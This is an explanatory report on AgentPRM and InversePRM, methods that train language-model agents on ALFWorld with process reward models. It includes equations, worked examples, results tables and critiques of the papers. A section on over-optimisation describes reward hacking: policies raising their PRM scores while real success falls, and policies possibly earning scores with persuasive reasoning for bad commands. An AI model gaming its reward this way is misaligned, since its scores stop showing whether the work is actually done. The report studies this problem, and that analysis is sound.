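# AgentPRM: process reward models for training and guiding LLM agents

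## Why agents are hard to train from success and failure alone

AgentPRM is a method for training language-model agents, programs in which a language model works through a task by issuing a command, reading the result, and issuing the next command. A second model, the process reward model (PRM), scores each action the agent might take, and training makes the agent more likely to choose high-scoring actions. Sanjiban Choudhury of Cornell University published the method in February 2025 in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*. The paper also introduced InversePRM, a variant that learns the scores from expert demonstrations. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with AgentPRM completed 88.1% of the test tasks in a text game of household chores. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, completed 65.7% with prompting alone.

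*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, November 2025) presents a different method with the same name as Choudhury's. It scores actions on two quantities, called promise and progress. This report uses "promise-and-progress AgentPRM" for that method and "AgentPRM" alone for Choudhury's.

### One task in ALFWorld

The text game is ALFWorld, which Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built by turning six kinds of chore from a robot simulator into text. It has 3,553 training tasks and 134 test tasks set in rooms the agent has never seen. One of Choudhury's examples is "heat mug and put it in cabinet". The game opens with a list of the furniture in the room, with no hint of where the mug is. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists the agent's few commands: go to a place, take or put an object, open, close, toggle, heat, cool, clean and look. When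 a command fails, the only response is "Nothing happens".

An efficient attempt might take eight of the thirty turns that Choudhury allows. The agent goes to the countertop and sees no mug, goes to the shelf and finds one, takes it, goes to the microwave, heats the mug, goes to the cabinet, opens it and puts the mug inside. In each turn, the agent writes some reasoning and a command, which together make up the action, and the game returns the result. The state is the whole history so far, because the agent sees only what it has uncovered and has to remember the rest. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, which here is the language model itself. A rollout is one complete attempt by that policy. The outcome reward, given at the end, is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

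Suppose a rollout ends at turn thirty with the mug hot but still in the agent's hand, so the reward is 0. The agent may have found the mug on its third turn, heated it by the sixth, and spent the other twenty-four opening and closing drawers. All thirty actions get the same 0, including the first six, which a good player would copy. An agent that searches clumsily through every drawer in the kitchen and then succeeds by luck likewise gets a 1 for every action.

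Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem, and it gets worse as attempts get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, puts agent tasks at 10 to 100 turns or more, and mentions one software-engineering set-up that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. If the only reward comes at the end, one bad tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of sound ones after it.

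An agent can still learn from outcomes alone, because over enough attempts helpful actions appear more often in successes than in failures, and averaging reveals the difference. But this can take many attempts. In *ArCHer*, Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to play Twenty Questions, where the score depends only on how soon the agent guesses the word. With PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, they saw stable improvement only when each update used at least 1,024 new games. A simulator can supply that many, but collecting them is slow and expensive when the agent has to interact with live websites or people.

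### Return, Q-value and advantage

Reinforcement learning has a standard vocabulary for how good an action is in the long run. The return of a rollout is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at turn $t$, $r$ is the reward, $T$ is the number of turns, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. In ALFWorld every reward before the last is zero, so discounting favours quick successes. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a success five turns ahead is worth $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$ now, and one fifteen turns ahead is worth about 0.46.

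The Q-value is the return to expect after taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{k-t}\, r(s_k, a_k) \;\middle|\; s_t, a_t\right]$$

The state value averages the Q-values over the actions the policy might choose, and the advantage is the difference between the two:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q^\pi(s,a)\right], \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

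Suppose the agent is holding the cold mug, and its policy goes to the microwave 60% of the time. From there, it completes the task in 80% of attempts. The other 40% of the time, it heads for the cabinet too early, and then it recovers and succeeds in only 30% of attempts. With no discount ($\gamma = 1$), the Q-values are 0.8 and 0.3, and the state value is $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.6$. Going to the microwave therefore has an advantage of $+0.2$, and going to the cabinet has an advantage of $-0.3$. These advantages measure how much each choice helped or hurt, which the final reward of 0 or 1 does not.

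Q-values also depend on the agent's current policy. If the agent learns to notice a cold mug and turn back, the Q-value of the cabinet might rise to 0.7 even though the kitchen hasn't changed. Scores learned from one policy's attempts therefore go out of date as the policy improves.

### Turns and tokens

A language-model agent chooses a whole action at each turn, and it writes that action by choosing one token, a small piece of text, at a time. Zhou and colleagues give the example of searching an online shop for a black queen-sized bed. The search is one decision at the turn level but a series of decisions at the token level, starting with "search", then an opening bracket, then "queen".

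Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to refine chatbots, works only at the token level. A reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and training adjusts the policy's choice of tokens so that its answers score higher. Each episode ends after one answer, so training cannot favour an action at turn 3 for what it makes possible at turn 12. According to Zhou and colleagues, this leads the model to try to resolve a request in a single reply by giving all the information it can, when it might be better to ask a question first.

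One could instead treat all the turns in an attempt as a single very long answer, but training would then have to propagate the final reward back through a huge number of tokens. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, ILQL, a token-level method, took more than ten days to converge on a task where imitating the best rollouts took less than a day.

A neater solution keeps the RLHF setup but replaces the reward model with a model that estimates the Q-value of a whole action. Each turn can then be treated as a single-answer problem, because the score already accounts for the action's later consequences. In Choudhury's method, the PRM is this learned $Q^\pi(s,a)$.

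### Process reward models in mathematics

The term "process reward model" (PRM) is older than its use for agents, and at first it meant something rather different. A PRM scored the steps of a solution, while an outcome reward model (ORM) scored the result, such as whether the final answer was right. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback, on grade-school word problems. Their annotators marked the first major mistake in solutions written by a language model, which gave 9,856 step labels across 1,560 solutions. Final answers were about equally accurate with either model. Using the PRM to choose among 96 sampled solutions left 14.1% of them wrong, and using the ORM left 14.8%. Reasoning errors differed more. Among problems with correct final answers, models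 trained by reinforcement learning only on final answers still made a reasoning error in at least 12.4% of cases, against 3.8% for the best process-based method.

Uesato and colleagues' ORM and PRM both gave a score after every step. The ORM learned to predict whether the solution would eventually be correct, while the PRM learned to judge whether the steps so far were correct. By those definitions, a model that estimates Q-values is closer to the ORM. What Choudhury calls a PRM also scores every step, but it does so by predicting the eventual outcome, as the ORM did.

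In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected far more human labels, about 800,000 (positive, negative or neutral) on the steps of 75,000 solutions to harder competition-style problems. When used to pick the best of many sampled solutions, their PRM got 78.2% of a 500-problem test set right, clearly beating an ORM. Because the two models had been trained on different data, the team also ran a smaller experiment with matched training sets, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Step labels again gave better results. The team attributed this to credit assignment, since step labels show where a failed solution went wrong, whereas an ORM has to infer the location.

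Labelling on that scale requires a lot of skilled labour. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced human labelling by redefining a good step as one with the potential to lead to the correct answer. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a language model write eight different endings, and checked the final answers. A "hard" label is 1 if any ending is right, and a "soft" label is the fraction that are right. If three of the eight are right, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. The soft label estimates an undiscounted Q-value for the policy that wrote the endings. Training a 7-billion-parameter model against the resulting PRM raised its score on the word problems from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% after training against an ORM.

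### What changes for agents

The older notion of a correct step still makes sense in mathematics, whatever the source of the labels, because an equation either follows from the one before it or doesn't. *LeanPRM* (2026), for example, grounds its step labels in the proof-checking software Lean. An agent's actions can't be checked this way. Xi and colleagues give the example of an agent browsing the web that clicks the wrong button and then presses "back". It is unclear whether the click was an error, since it only used up two turns. They also describe an agent that has to leave the page where it wants to post a comment because it must log in first. The detour looks like a step away from the goal but is unavoidable. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) likewise argues that the worth of an agent's action has to come from an estimate of where it eventually leads.

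In the mug task, an agent that puts the wrong object in the microwave can take it out again. This mistake is a minor setback at turn 5, but the same command at turn 28 makes the agent fail the task. A Q-value can represent this difference, which a label of "correct" or "incorrect" can't.

The other change is that the agent acts on something outside itself. When a model writes the next line of a proof, the new state is the old text plus that line, so a search program can generate many possible continuations and compare them before committing to any. Choudhury's agents have to act before they learn what an action does, and the result may be uncertain. In ALFWorld, the uncertainty comes largely from what the agent cannot see, such as whether there is a mug in a closed drawer. Beam search extends several promising sequences in parallel, so its practicality depends on whether the environment allows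 several branches to be tried. Choudhury concludes that it is impractical in such settings because nobody can list the future states in advance. That is too strong as a general rule, since Xi and colleagues, who assume that actions have fixed effects, run beam search with their PRM.

### ArCHer and LEAP

Zhou and colleagues' ArCHer used a learned Q-value as the reward model a year before Choudhury did. It uses temporal-difference learning to train a critic, a model that estimates Q-values and state values for whole turns. Each update moves an action's Q-value towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The critic can therefore learn without waiting for an attempt to end, and it can reuse old attempts. Within each turn, a second algorithm trains the model's token choices, using the critic's advantage for the completed action as the reward. On Twenty Questions,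 ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000 samples to reach a score that took PPO over 100,000. Some of that reduction must come from reusing data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of better credit assignment.

Choudhury criticizes ArCHer for reporting results only on small models such as GPT-2, which is mostly fair. The main experiments used a GPT-2 with about 100 million parameters. Zhou and colleagues also ran one test with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which learned much faster than GPT-2 on an easy version of Twenty Questions with ten possible words. ArCHer is also complicated. In the main version, the critic consists of two Q-models and two value models, with slowly updated duplicates to keep them stable.

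The other forerunner is Choudhury's own earlier work with Sodhi. *Better than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024) presented LEAP, which avoids reinforcement learning. The paper called reinforcement learning "impractical" for language-model agents because of the endless range of reasoning an agent can write. In LEAP, when the agent fails a task, a teacher model rewrites its reasoning and action at each turn. The teacher has privileged information, such as the mug's location, and is instructed to use it without revealing it, so it might remark that mugs are often on shelves. The agent then trains on the corrections. On ALFWorld's unseen rooms, this raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from 65.7% to 91.8%. The teacher, GPT-4o, scored 65.7% when it attempted the tasks without the privileged information.

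Training students with a teacher that has extra information can fail if the teacher uses that information too freely. Choudhury and Sodhi varied how much the teacher was restricted in using it. After one round of training, students succeeded in 73.1% of tasks with the most restricted teacher, 91% with a moderately restricted one, and 5.22% with the least restricted one. Students of the least restricted teacher were learning to act on facts they would never have at test time.

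Four months later, Choudhury returned to reinforcement learning with a simpler design, AgentPRM. It runs many attempts, averages the outcomes for each action, and fits a PRM to those averages. Existing RLHF software can then do the rest with almost no changes. AgentPRM needs neither a privileged teacher nor a critic that learns from its own estimates, but it is less data-efficient than ArCHer because the accuracy of each average depends on how many finished attempts it includes.

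## Training an agent with AgentPRM, stage by stage

AgentPRM alternates between training a PRM and training a policy. The current policy plays the training games, the results become training data for the PRM, and the PRM supplies the reward for improving the policy. The loop then repeats with the improved policy. Choudhury calls the starting policy π0 and the policy after one pass π1. At the end, he keeps the policy that does best on validation tasks. The only new software is the part that turns games into scores, which Choudhury wrote as a light wrapper around Open Instruct, an open-source library for fine-tuning language models.

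### Collecting rollouts and computing targets

The policy from the previous pass, $\pi_{i-1}$, plays each training game several times. Many games run in parallel: the program sends the model a batch of states, gets back a batch of actions, and moves every game on by one turn. It then files the finished attempts in a dictionary under each state-action pair they passed through. The target for a pair is the average return of the attempts filed under it:

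$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}(s,a)|} \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{G}(s,a)} \; \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{k-t}\, r_k$$

Here $\mathcal{G}(s,a)$ is the set of attempts in which the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, $t$ is the turn at which it did so, and $T$ is the length of the attempt.

Suppose that in four rollouts the agent has the same history, is holding the cold mug, and goes to the microwave. Two of the rollouts succeed five turns later, one succeeds ten turns later, and one runs out of time. With a discount factor of 0.95 (an illustrative value, since Choudhury's paper gives none), the target is

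$$\hat{Q} = \frac{0.95^5 + 0.95^5 + 0.95^{10} + 0}{4} \approx \frac{0.77 + 0.77 + 0.60 + 0}{4} \approx 0.54$$

Without discounting, the average would be 0.75. Four attempts give only a rough estimate. If the true chance of success were 75%, the undiscounted average would have a standard error of about 0.22.

The paper is unclear about how many attempts each game gets. For the main experiment, Choudhury reports 10,000 rollouts per iteration, or about three for each of the 3,257 training games. A later comparison lists the same success rates with 70,000 rollouts, or about 21 per game. Choudhury and Sodhi have published thirteen trained models on Hugging Face's *RL LLM AGENT* page, and the name of one PRM from a later iteration ends in "70k", so the larger number is probably right for at least part of the run. At roughly 15 turns per attempt, 70,000 rollouts means about a million turns of play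 per iteration. The page has no public datasets, so anyone repeating the work has to generate the rollouts again.

The averaging also depends on what counts as the same action, because an action consists of reasoning followed by a command. Choudhury writes that the dictionary uses a hash of each state-action pair, a short code that is identical for identical text, but doesn't specify whether the hash includes the reasoning. If it does, most targets would be based on a single attempt, because a model seldom words its reasoning the same way twice and so two attempts will rarely match.

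Grouping by command alone would be easier to justify. AgentPRM appears to use the LEAP prompt, which Choudhury and Sodhi printed in full. It gives the agent a list of allowed commands to copy from and a history of its past observations and commands, but not its past reasoning. Once the agent has issued a command, its reasoning can't affect the rest of the game, so two responses that give different reasons for going to the microwave have the same true Q-value.

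Even with this looser matching, attempts at the same game soon diverge, so most of the averaging happens in the early turns. Exact matches would be even rarer on live websites, where a page's text can change between visits.

Choudhury considered Monte Carlo tree search, which would revisit states by design. A tree search decides where to explore next using statistics on the actions it has already tried, so each simulation depends on earlier results. That makes the search hard to spread over many machines. Independent rollouts need no such coordination, and Choudhury found them much simpler to run, but they give the program no control over which states get many visits.

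### Fitting the PRM

The PRM starts as a copy of Llama 3.2 3B, the same 3-billion-parameter model as the policy. It reads a state and an action and outputs a number between 0 and 1, written $Q_\phi(s,a)$, or $p$ for short. For each example, the loss is the binary cross-entropy between $p$ and the target, and training minimises its average over the data:

$$\ell(p, \hat{Q}) = -\hat{Q}\log p \;-\; (1-\hat{Q})\log(1-p)$$

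Classifiers normally use this loss with labels of 0 or 1, but it works equally well with soft labels. For any one example, the loss is lowest when the prediction equals the target. The microwave action has a target of 0.54, so a prediction of 0.54 gives a loss of about 0.69, while an overconfident prediction of 0.9 gives about 1.12.

This loss is linear in the target, so training on four separate returns for the same action pulls the prediction towards the same value as training on their average. Grouping the returns therefore changes only how much weight the action gets. The PRM also pools evidence from similar states, as any neural network does, so a target based on one lucky attempt does less damage if the data contains many comparable attempts.

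### Updating the policy

To improve the policy, the program takes states from the rollouts and has the policy write new responses to them. The PRM scores two responses to the same state, and online DPO adjusts the policy to make the higher-scoring one likelier and the other less likely. No game runs during this stage. The agent never carries out the new actions, so the PRM's score is the only evidence of whether they are any good. The objective is

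$$\pi_i = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q_\phi(s,a) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{i-1}(\cdot|s)\big)\Big]$$

The outer average is over states from the rollouts. The first term is the average PRM score of the policy's actions. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

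If training could solve this exactly, the new probability of each action would be proportional to its old probability times $\exp(Q_\phi(s,a)/\beta)$. In the earlier cold-mug example, the agent chooses the microwave 60% of the time and the cabinet 40%, and their Q-values are 0.8 and 0.3. With $\beta = 1$, the update raises the microwave's probability to 71%. With $\beta = 0.25$ it rises to 92%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ to more than 99%. A small $\beta$ thus makes the agent's choices depend almost entirely on the PRM's scores, which is good only if those scores are right. Choudhury's paper doesn't state the value used and refers readers to the code. Online DPO only approximates this solution, because its usual form takes into account which response scored higher but not by how much.

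Choudhury penalises distance from $\pi_{i-1}$, rather than from the original SFT model $\pi_0$ as is usual in RLHF, because the PRM learned from $\pi_{i-1}$'s rollouts. The PRM's scores become less reliable for states and actions further from those in the rollouts, and its targets also depend on $\pi_{i-1}$ playing the rest of the game. Tying every update to $\pi_0$ would pull the agent back towards behaviour that the latest rollouts may hardly contain. Because the reference moves, three small updates can still take the policy a long way. Choudhury relates this to conservative policy iteration, an older reinforcement-learning method that limits each policy change so that the value estimates stay valid.

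### Using the PRM at test time

The finished policy can act alone or with the PRM as a guide. In Best-of-N, the policy writes N responses at each turn, the PRM scores them all, and the agent carries out the highest-scoring one. Choudhury mostly uses N = 16. The final policy averages 12.5 turns per attempt in this mode, so an average attempt takes 200 responses and 200 scores. Only one command per turn reaches the environment, so the agent can use this method even where actions are irreversible. Choosing among whole attempts, as Xi and colleagues do, takes N complete runs of the task.

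### Results on ALFWorld

Choudhury ran three iterations, starting from a policy trained with SFT, and tested each policy on the games in unseen rooms. The scores for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from using the same prompt with no additional training.

| Policy | Success rate | Games completed | Average turns | Success with Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 (SFT only) | 64.9% | 87 | 14.9 | 67.9% |
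| π1 | 73.9% | 99 | 14.0 | 84.3% |
| π2 | 85.8% | 115 | 12.6 | 88.8% |
| π3 | 88.1% | 118 | 12.7 | 91.0% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 65.7% | 88 | 20.2 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 76.1% | 102 | 19.0 | – |

The numbers of games are calculated from the percentages. Choudhury gives the number of test games as 134 in the text and 136 in the table captions, but only 134 fits the percentages. A score of 88.1% is 118 games out of 134, and no whole number of games out of 136 gives that percentage. The scores for the six types of chore also add up to 134.

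The agent gained 31 games over the whole run. That is more than four standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation. The gain from π2 to π3 was only three games, or 2.2 percentage points, while the standard error of π3's score is about 2.8 points. Best-of-16 adds four more games. Neither of these last two gains is distinguishable from luck on the published figures, and the 12-game gain from the first iteration is not conclusive by itself either. These standard errors cover only the luck of which games are in the test set. Choudhury reports one result per policy, with no repeated training runs to show how much results vary.

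π0 had already nearly matched GPT-4o before any AgentPRM training, completing 87 games to GPT-4o's 88. Choudhury does not describe the data behind π0, but for LEAP, Choudhury and Sodhi used the demonstrations that come with ALFWorld and had GPT-4o write the reasoning for each command. This head start matters because an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with no fine-tuning completed only one test game (0.7%) in the LEAP experiments, and a policy that weak would give AgentPRM almost nothing but zeros to average. The results show that AgentPRM can improve an agent that already succeeds fairly often, but they don't show whether it could train one from scratch.

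The small trained model, π3, did better than GPT-4o on chores with a fixed procedure, such as finding an object, taking it to the sink, cleaning it and putting it away. It completed 70 of the 75 games that involve cleaning, heating or cooling something, while GPT-4o completed 35. GPT-4o did better on the 41 games that only involve moving one or two objects, completing 35 to π3's 30. These games have little procedure to learn and depend more on searching well. π3's worst category was moving two objects, where it completed 11 of 17 games, and Best-of-16 raised that to 14.

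Choudhury's table also includes AdaPlanner, a prompting method built on GPT-3, at 91.7%. Choudhury reasonably treats the comparison as unfair because AdaPlanner gets several attempts at the same test game. LEAP's larger model had also scored slightly higher than AgentPRM in a single attempt, with the help of its privileged teacher. AgentPRM's result is impressive for a 3-billion-parameter model learning mostly from wins and losses, but it comes from a single benchmark with short games, a fixed list of commands and a simulator that takes little compute to run.

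### Absolute scores or rankings

AgentPRM trains the PRM to predict the value of an action but uses these predictions only to compare actions in the same state, both in online DPO and in Best-of-N. Learning the comparison directly might be easier. A state near the end of a game has high Q-values whatever the agent does next, and a PRM that predicts absolute values has to learn this even though it doesn't help choose an action.

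Choudhury tested this by collecting the actions tried in each state and pairing those whose estimated Q-values differed by more than a set margin. The PRM then trained on the pairs with a Bradley–Terry loss, the standard loss for learning from preferences:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a_1,a_2)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\left(Q_\phi(s,a_1)-Q_\phi(s,a_2)\right)\right]$$

Here $a_1$ is the better action and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. With PRMs trained on 70,000 rollouts, the two losses led to about the same success rate, which surprised Choudhury. One explanation in the paper is that ranking needs at least two actions from the same state, so it can't use states that came up only once. The ranking PRM may have learned more from each example but had far fewer examples.

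That explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it here by training with both losses on the same states. For now, absolute values are more convenient because they use every turn and the resulting score estimates the expected return. A ranking score doesn't estimate the return, because adding the same amount to the score of every action in a state leaves the loss unchanged.

### When the score rises and success falls

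Within each iteration, the success rate rises and then levels off. Choudhury attributes this to over-optimisation, in which the policy finds responses that the PRM scores too highly. The clearest example is a PRM trained on 10,000 rollouts. After 400 training steps, the policy's success rate fell from 82% to 70%, while its average PRM score on validation data kept rising.

Some of this is unavoidable when a policy trains against an imperfect score. If sixteen responses are equally good and the PRM's errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will exceed the true value by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, because picking the maximum favours upward errors. Online DPO repeats this selection thousands of times and updates the policy after each batch, so the errors accumulate. The same effect limits Best-of-N. Choudhury tried N up to 32 and found that π0 and π1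 benefited most, while π2 and π3 gained little, partly because they had less room to improve and partly because of over-optimisation.

The PRM reads the policy's reasoning along with its command, so the policy could also raise its score by writing more persuasive reasoning for the same bad command. Choudhury did not test for this, but PRMs for mathematics have this weakness. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that leading PRMs reward text that merely sounds like careful reasoning and often miss deliberately planted errors. Models trained against those PRMs reached nearly perfect PRM scores while getting less than 4% of the mathematics right. AgentPRM's fall from 82% to 70% is mild by comparison, perhaps because its PRM learns from real outcomes and its policy has to stay close to the policy that produced those outcomes.

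Choudhury names two causes of over-optimisation: a policy that drifts too far from the PRM's training data, and a PRM trained on too few rollouts. The KL penalty addresses the first, and more data addresses the second. To look for a warning sign that didn't require playing games, Choudhury trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping their scores would diverge once the policy began exploiting one of them. Instead, all the scores rose together, probably because PRMs that learn from the same policy's rollouts make similar errors. The reliable check is still to measure the success rate during training and stop when it falls, which is easy in ALFWorld but much harder where each attempt is slow or costs money.

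*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) adds the PRM's scores to a verifiable outcome reward in a form that provably leaves the best policy unchanged, so the model can't gain by raising its PRM scores at the expense of the outcome. This method doesn't carry over directly to AgentPRM, whose policy update uses no outcome reward. Outcomes affect that update only through the PRM's training data.

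Repeating the loop did help. The new PRM is trained on fresh rollouts from the updated policy, so actions that the old PRM overrated now get low targets. With the new PRM, π2 made most of its gains within the first 150 steps, whereas π1 made its gains only after that point. Choudhury suggests that this is because the second PRM was trained on more successful attempts.

Improvement had nearly stopped by the third iteration. Choudhury attributes this to the limited capacity of a 3-billion-parameter model, but the Best-of-16 result gives some reason to doubt that explanation. When the PRM chose among its responses, the same model completed 122 games instead of 118, so it could already write better actions than the ones it usually chose. A four-game difference is weak evidence, but the PRM's errors or the training method may have set the limit instead.

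## Using demonstrations and better exploration

AgentPRM can learn only if each attempt is marked as a success or failure. ALFWorld does this automatically, but many tasks have no such check, and writing one means anticipating every way to succeed or fail. InversePRM is meant for these tasks, but it requires recordings of an expert doing them. The expert can be a person, a hand-written program or a prompted language model. The agent still has to practise in the environment, but its attempts don't have to be scored.

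Users still need some success signal, because someone has to judge the validation attempts used to choose which policy to keep. A person could judge a hundred attempts, but not the tens of thousands that AgentPRM needs.

### Inferring a reward from an expert

The obvious way to use demonstrations is SFT, which trains the model to repeat the expert's action in each state the expert visited. SFT gives no guidance in states the expert never reached, such as a kitchen where the agent has just put the wrong object in the microwave. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes inverse reinforcement learning as a search for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is close to optimal. A policy can then train on that reward in whatever states it reaches.

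Choudhury sets this up as a contest between a reward $r$ and a policy $\pi$, where $\pi^*$ is the expert:

$$\min_\pi \max_r \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[r(s^*,a^*)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(s,a)\right]$$

The reward side searches for the function that best separates the expert from the learner, giving high values to the expert's actions and low values to the learner's. The policy side then changes the learner's behaviour to earn more of that reward, which narrows the gap between the learner's reward and the expert's. If the learner takes the same actions in the same states as often as the expert does, the gap is zero for every possible reward function.

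In practice, training alternates between updating the reward and updating the learner. Each new reward has to separate the expert from all earlier versions of the learner, not just the latest. Otherwise, a learner that had stopped opening drawers at random could start again once the reward no longer penalised it.

### From rewards to Q-values

The $r$ in this contest is the reward for a single turn, whereas a PRM estimates a Q-value, which also includes later rewards. A direct implementation would be far too slow, because it would have to propose a reward, run the whole AgentPRM loop to find the Q-values it implies, adjust the reward and repeat.

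Choudhury avoids the inner loop by rearranging the definition of a Q-value. The Q-value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted Q-value of whatever the policy does next:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[Q^\pi(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the next action. Moving the last term to the other side gives

$$r(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[Q^\pi(s',a')\right]$$

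For a given policy, any set of Q-values therefore implies a set of one-turn rewards, and training can search over Q-values directly. The two descriptions agree because the discounted rewards along an attempt add up to the Q-value of the first action, as long as the Q-value after the last turn is zero. Each $\gamma Q(s',a')$ cancels against the next turn's Q-value. Choudhury's formulas don't cover the last turn, so an implementation has to set the Q-value after it to zero.

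Imitation learning has long used this substitution, and Choudhury cites IQ-Learn, a 2021 method built on it. Several of the models on Hugging Face have "iqlearn" in their names and are probably the InversePRM models.

### Training the PRM as a classifier

InversePRM keeps AgentPRM's three-stage structure but changes the first two stages. The first stage builds a positive and a negative set of transitions (state, action, next state). The positive set comes from the expert and stays fixed. The negative set comes from the learner's rollouts, and each iteration adds transitions from the latest policy, $\pi_{i-1}$.

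The program then replaces the next action in every transition in both sets with one sampled from $\pi_{i-1}$, because the PRM estimates what will happen if the current policy takes over. Suppose the expert takes a cold mug to the microwave and then heats it. The stored transition keeps the trip to the microwave, but the next action becomes whatever the learner would do there, which might be to open a drawer. The learner's older transitions also need new next actions because they came from outdated policies.

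In the second stage, the PRM learns to tell the two sets apart. It scores the action and the sampled next action, and the difference

$$d = Q_\phi(s,a) - \gamma\, Q_\phi(s',a')$$

goes through the sigmoid function $\sigma$ to give the probability that the transition came from the expert. Take an expert transition with Q-values of 2.0 and then 1.5, and a discount factor of 0.9. The difference is $2.0 - 0.9 \times 1.5 = 0.65$, which gives a probability of 0.66. If a learner's transition has Q-values of 1.2 and 1.5, the difference is $-0.15$ and the probability is 0.46. Training pushes the expert's difference up and the learner's down. These scores have no natural upper limit and don't estimate the chance of success, as AgentPRM's do, but they can still rank actions in the same state.

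The loss in Choudhury's paper appears to have a sign error. It has a minus sign before the expert term and a plus sign before the learner term, and the algorithm minimises the total. With those signs, training could lower the loss without limit by rating the learner's transitions as more and more expert-like. In the example, the learner's term is $\log(1-0.46) \approx -0.62$, and it would fall to about $-5$ if the difference rose to 5. The standard binary cross-entropy has a minus sign before both terms:

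$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^+}\left[\log \sigma(d)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^-}\left[\log\left(1-\sigma(d)\right)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}^+$ is the expert set and $\mathcal{D}^-$ is the learner set. The expert transition then contributes a loss of 0.42 and the learner transition 0.62. The printed signs are probably a misprint, since the reported results would be hard to explain if the experiments had used them, but anyone reimplementing the method should compare the formula with the released code. The third stage is AgentPRM's policy update, using scores from the new PRM.

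### Results on ALFWorld

The expert in Choudhury's test was an 8-billion-parameter model trained with LEAP, his earlier method that uses a privileged teacher. The expert supplied 10,000 demonstrations. The learner started from the same 3-billion-parameter policy as in the AgentPRM experiments and trained for two iterations.

| Policy | Success rate | Games completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
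| SFT on the demonstrations | 63.4% | 85 | 13.9 |
| AgentPRM π1 | 73.9% | 99 | 14.0 |
| AgentPRM π2 | 85.8% | 115 | 12.6 |
| InversePRM π1 | 82.8% | 111 | 13.1 |
| InversePRM π2 | 86.6% | 116 | 12.5 |
| LEAP expert | 91.0% | 122 | 11.9 |

The numbers of games are again calculated from the percentages. InversePRM wins 31 more games than SFT, far too many to be explained by chance. Choudhury attributes this to InversePRM practising in the environment and learning from its own mistakes, whereas a model trained only to imitate can't recover once it departs from the expert's path. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because InversePRM started from π0, which had already been trained with SFT on other data.

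InversePRM leads AgentPRM by 12 games after one iteration, which is suggestive, and by one game after two, which means nothing. The scores for the six types of chore add up to 117 games for InversePRM's π2, one more than the overall percentage implies, so the discrepancy is as large as the second lead. AgentPRM reached 118 games in its third iteration, which InversePRM didn't have.

Almost all of the gap between π2 and its expert comes from chores that involve moving two objects, where π2 completed 11 of 17 games and the expert completed 16. On the other five types of chore, they differ by at most one game.

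The PRM was much more useful for training than for picking actions at test time. Using it to choose among up to 32 of π0's responses at each turn raised the success rate only from 64.9% to 69.0%, while training π0 against the same PRM raised it to 82.8%. Choosing among the trained policy's responses in the same way brought the rate to 88.0%. Choudhury concludes that the quality of the policy matters more than the number of samples. This is probably because selection can only use responses the policy already produces in a given state, whereas what the policy learns in one state during training can improve its responses in others.

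Choudhury also says that InversePRM learns from far fewer samples than AgentPRM, but he gives two figures for AgentPRM's rollouts, 70,000 and 10,000, and the claim holds only for the first. InversePRM used 10,000 expert demonstrations and kept its negative set at 10,000 learner attempts. If AgentPRM had 70,000 rollouts, InversePRM did better after one iteration with less than a third of the data. If AgentPRM had 10,000, InversePRM had twice as much data, half of it from an expert. Neither comparison includes the resources used to make the expert.

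The larger figure is probably right. Demonstrations should help either way, because AgentPRM can reward a good action only after the agent happens to try it, and an expert's attempts contain good actions from the start.

### Learning quality rather than style

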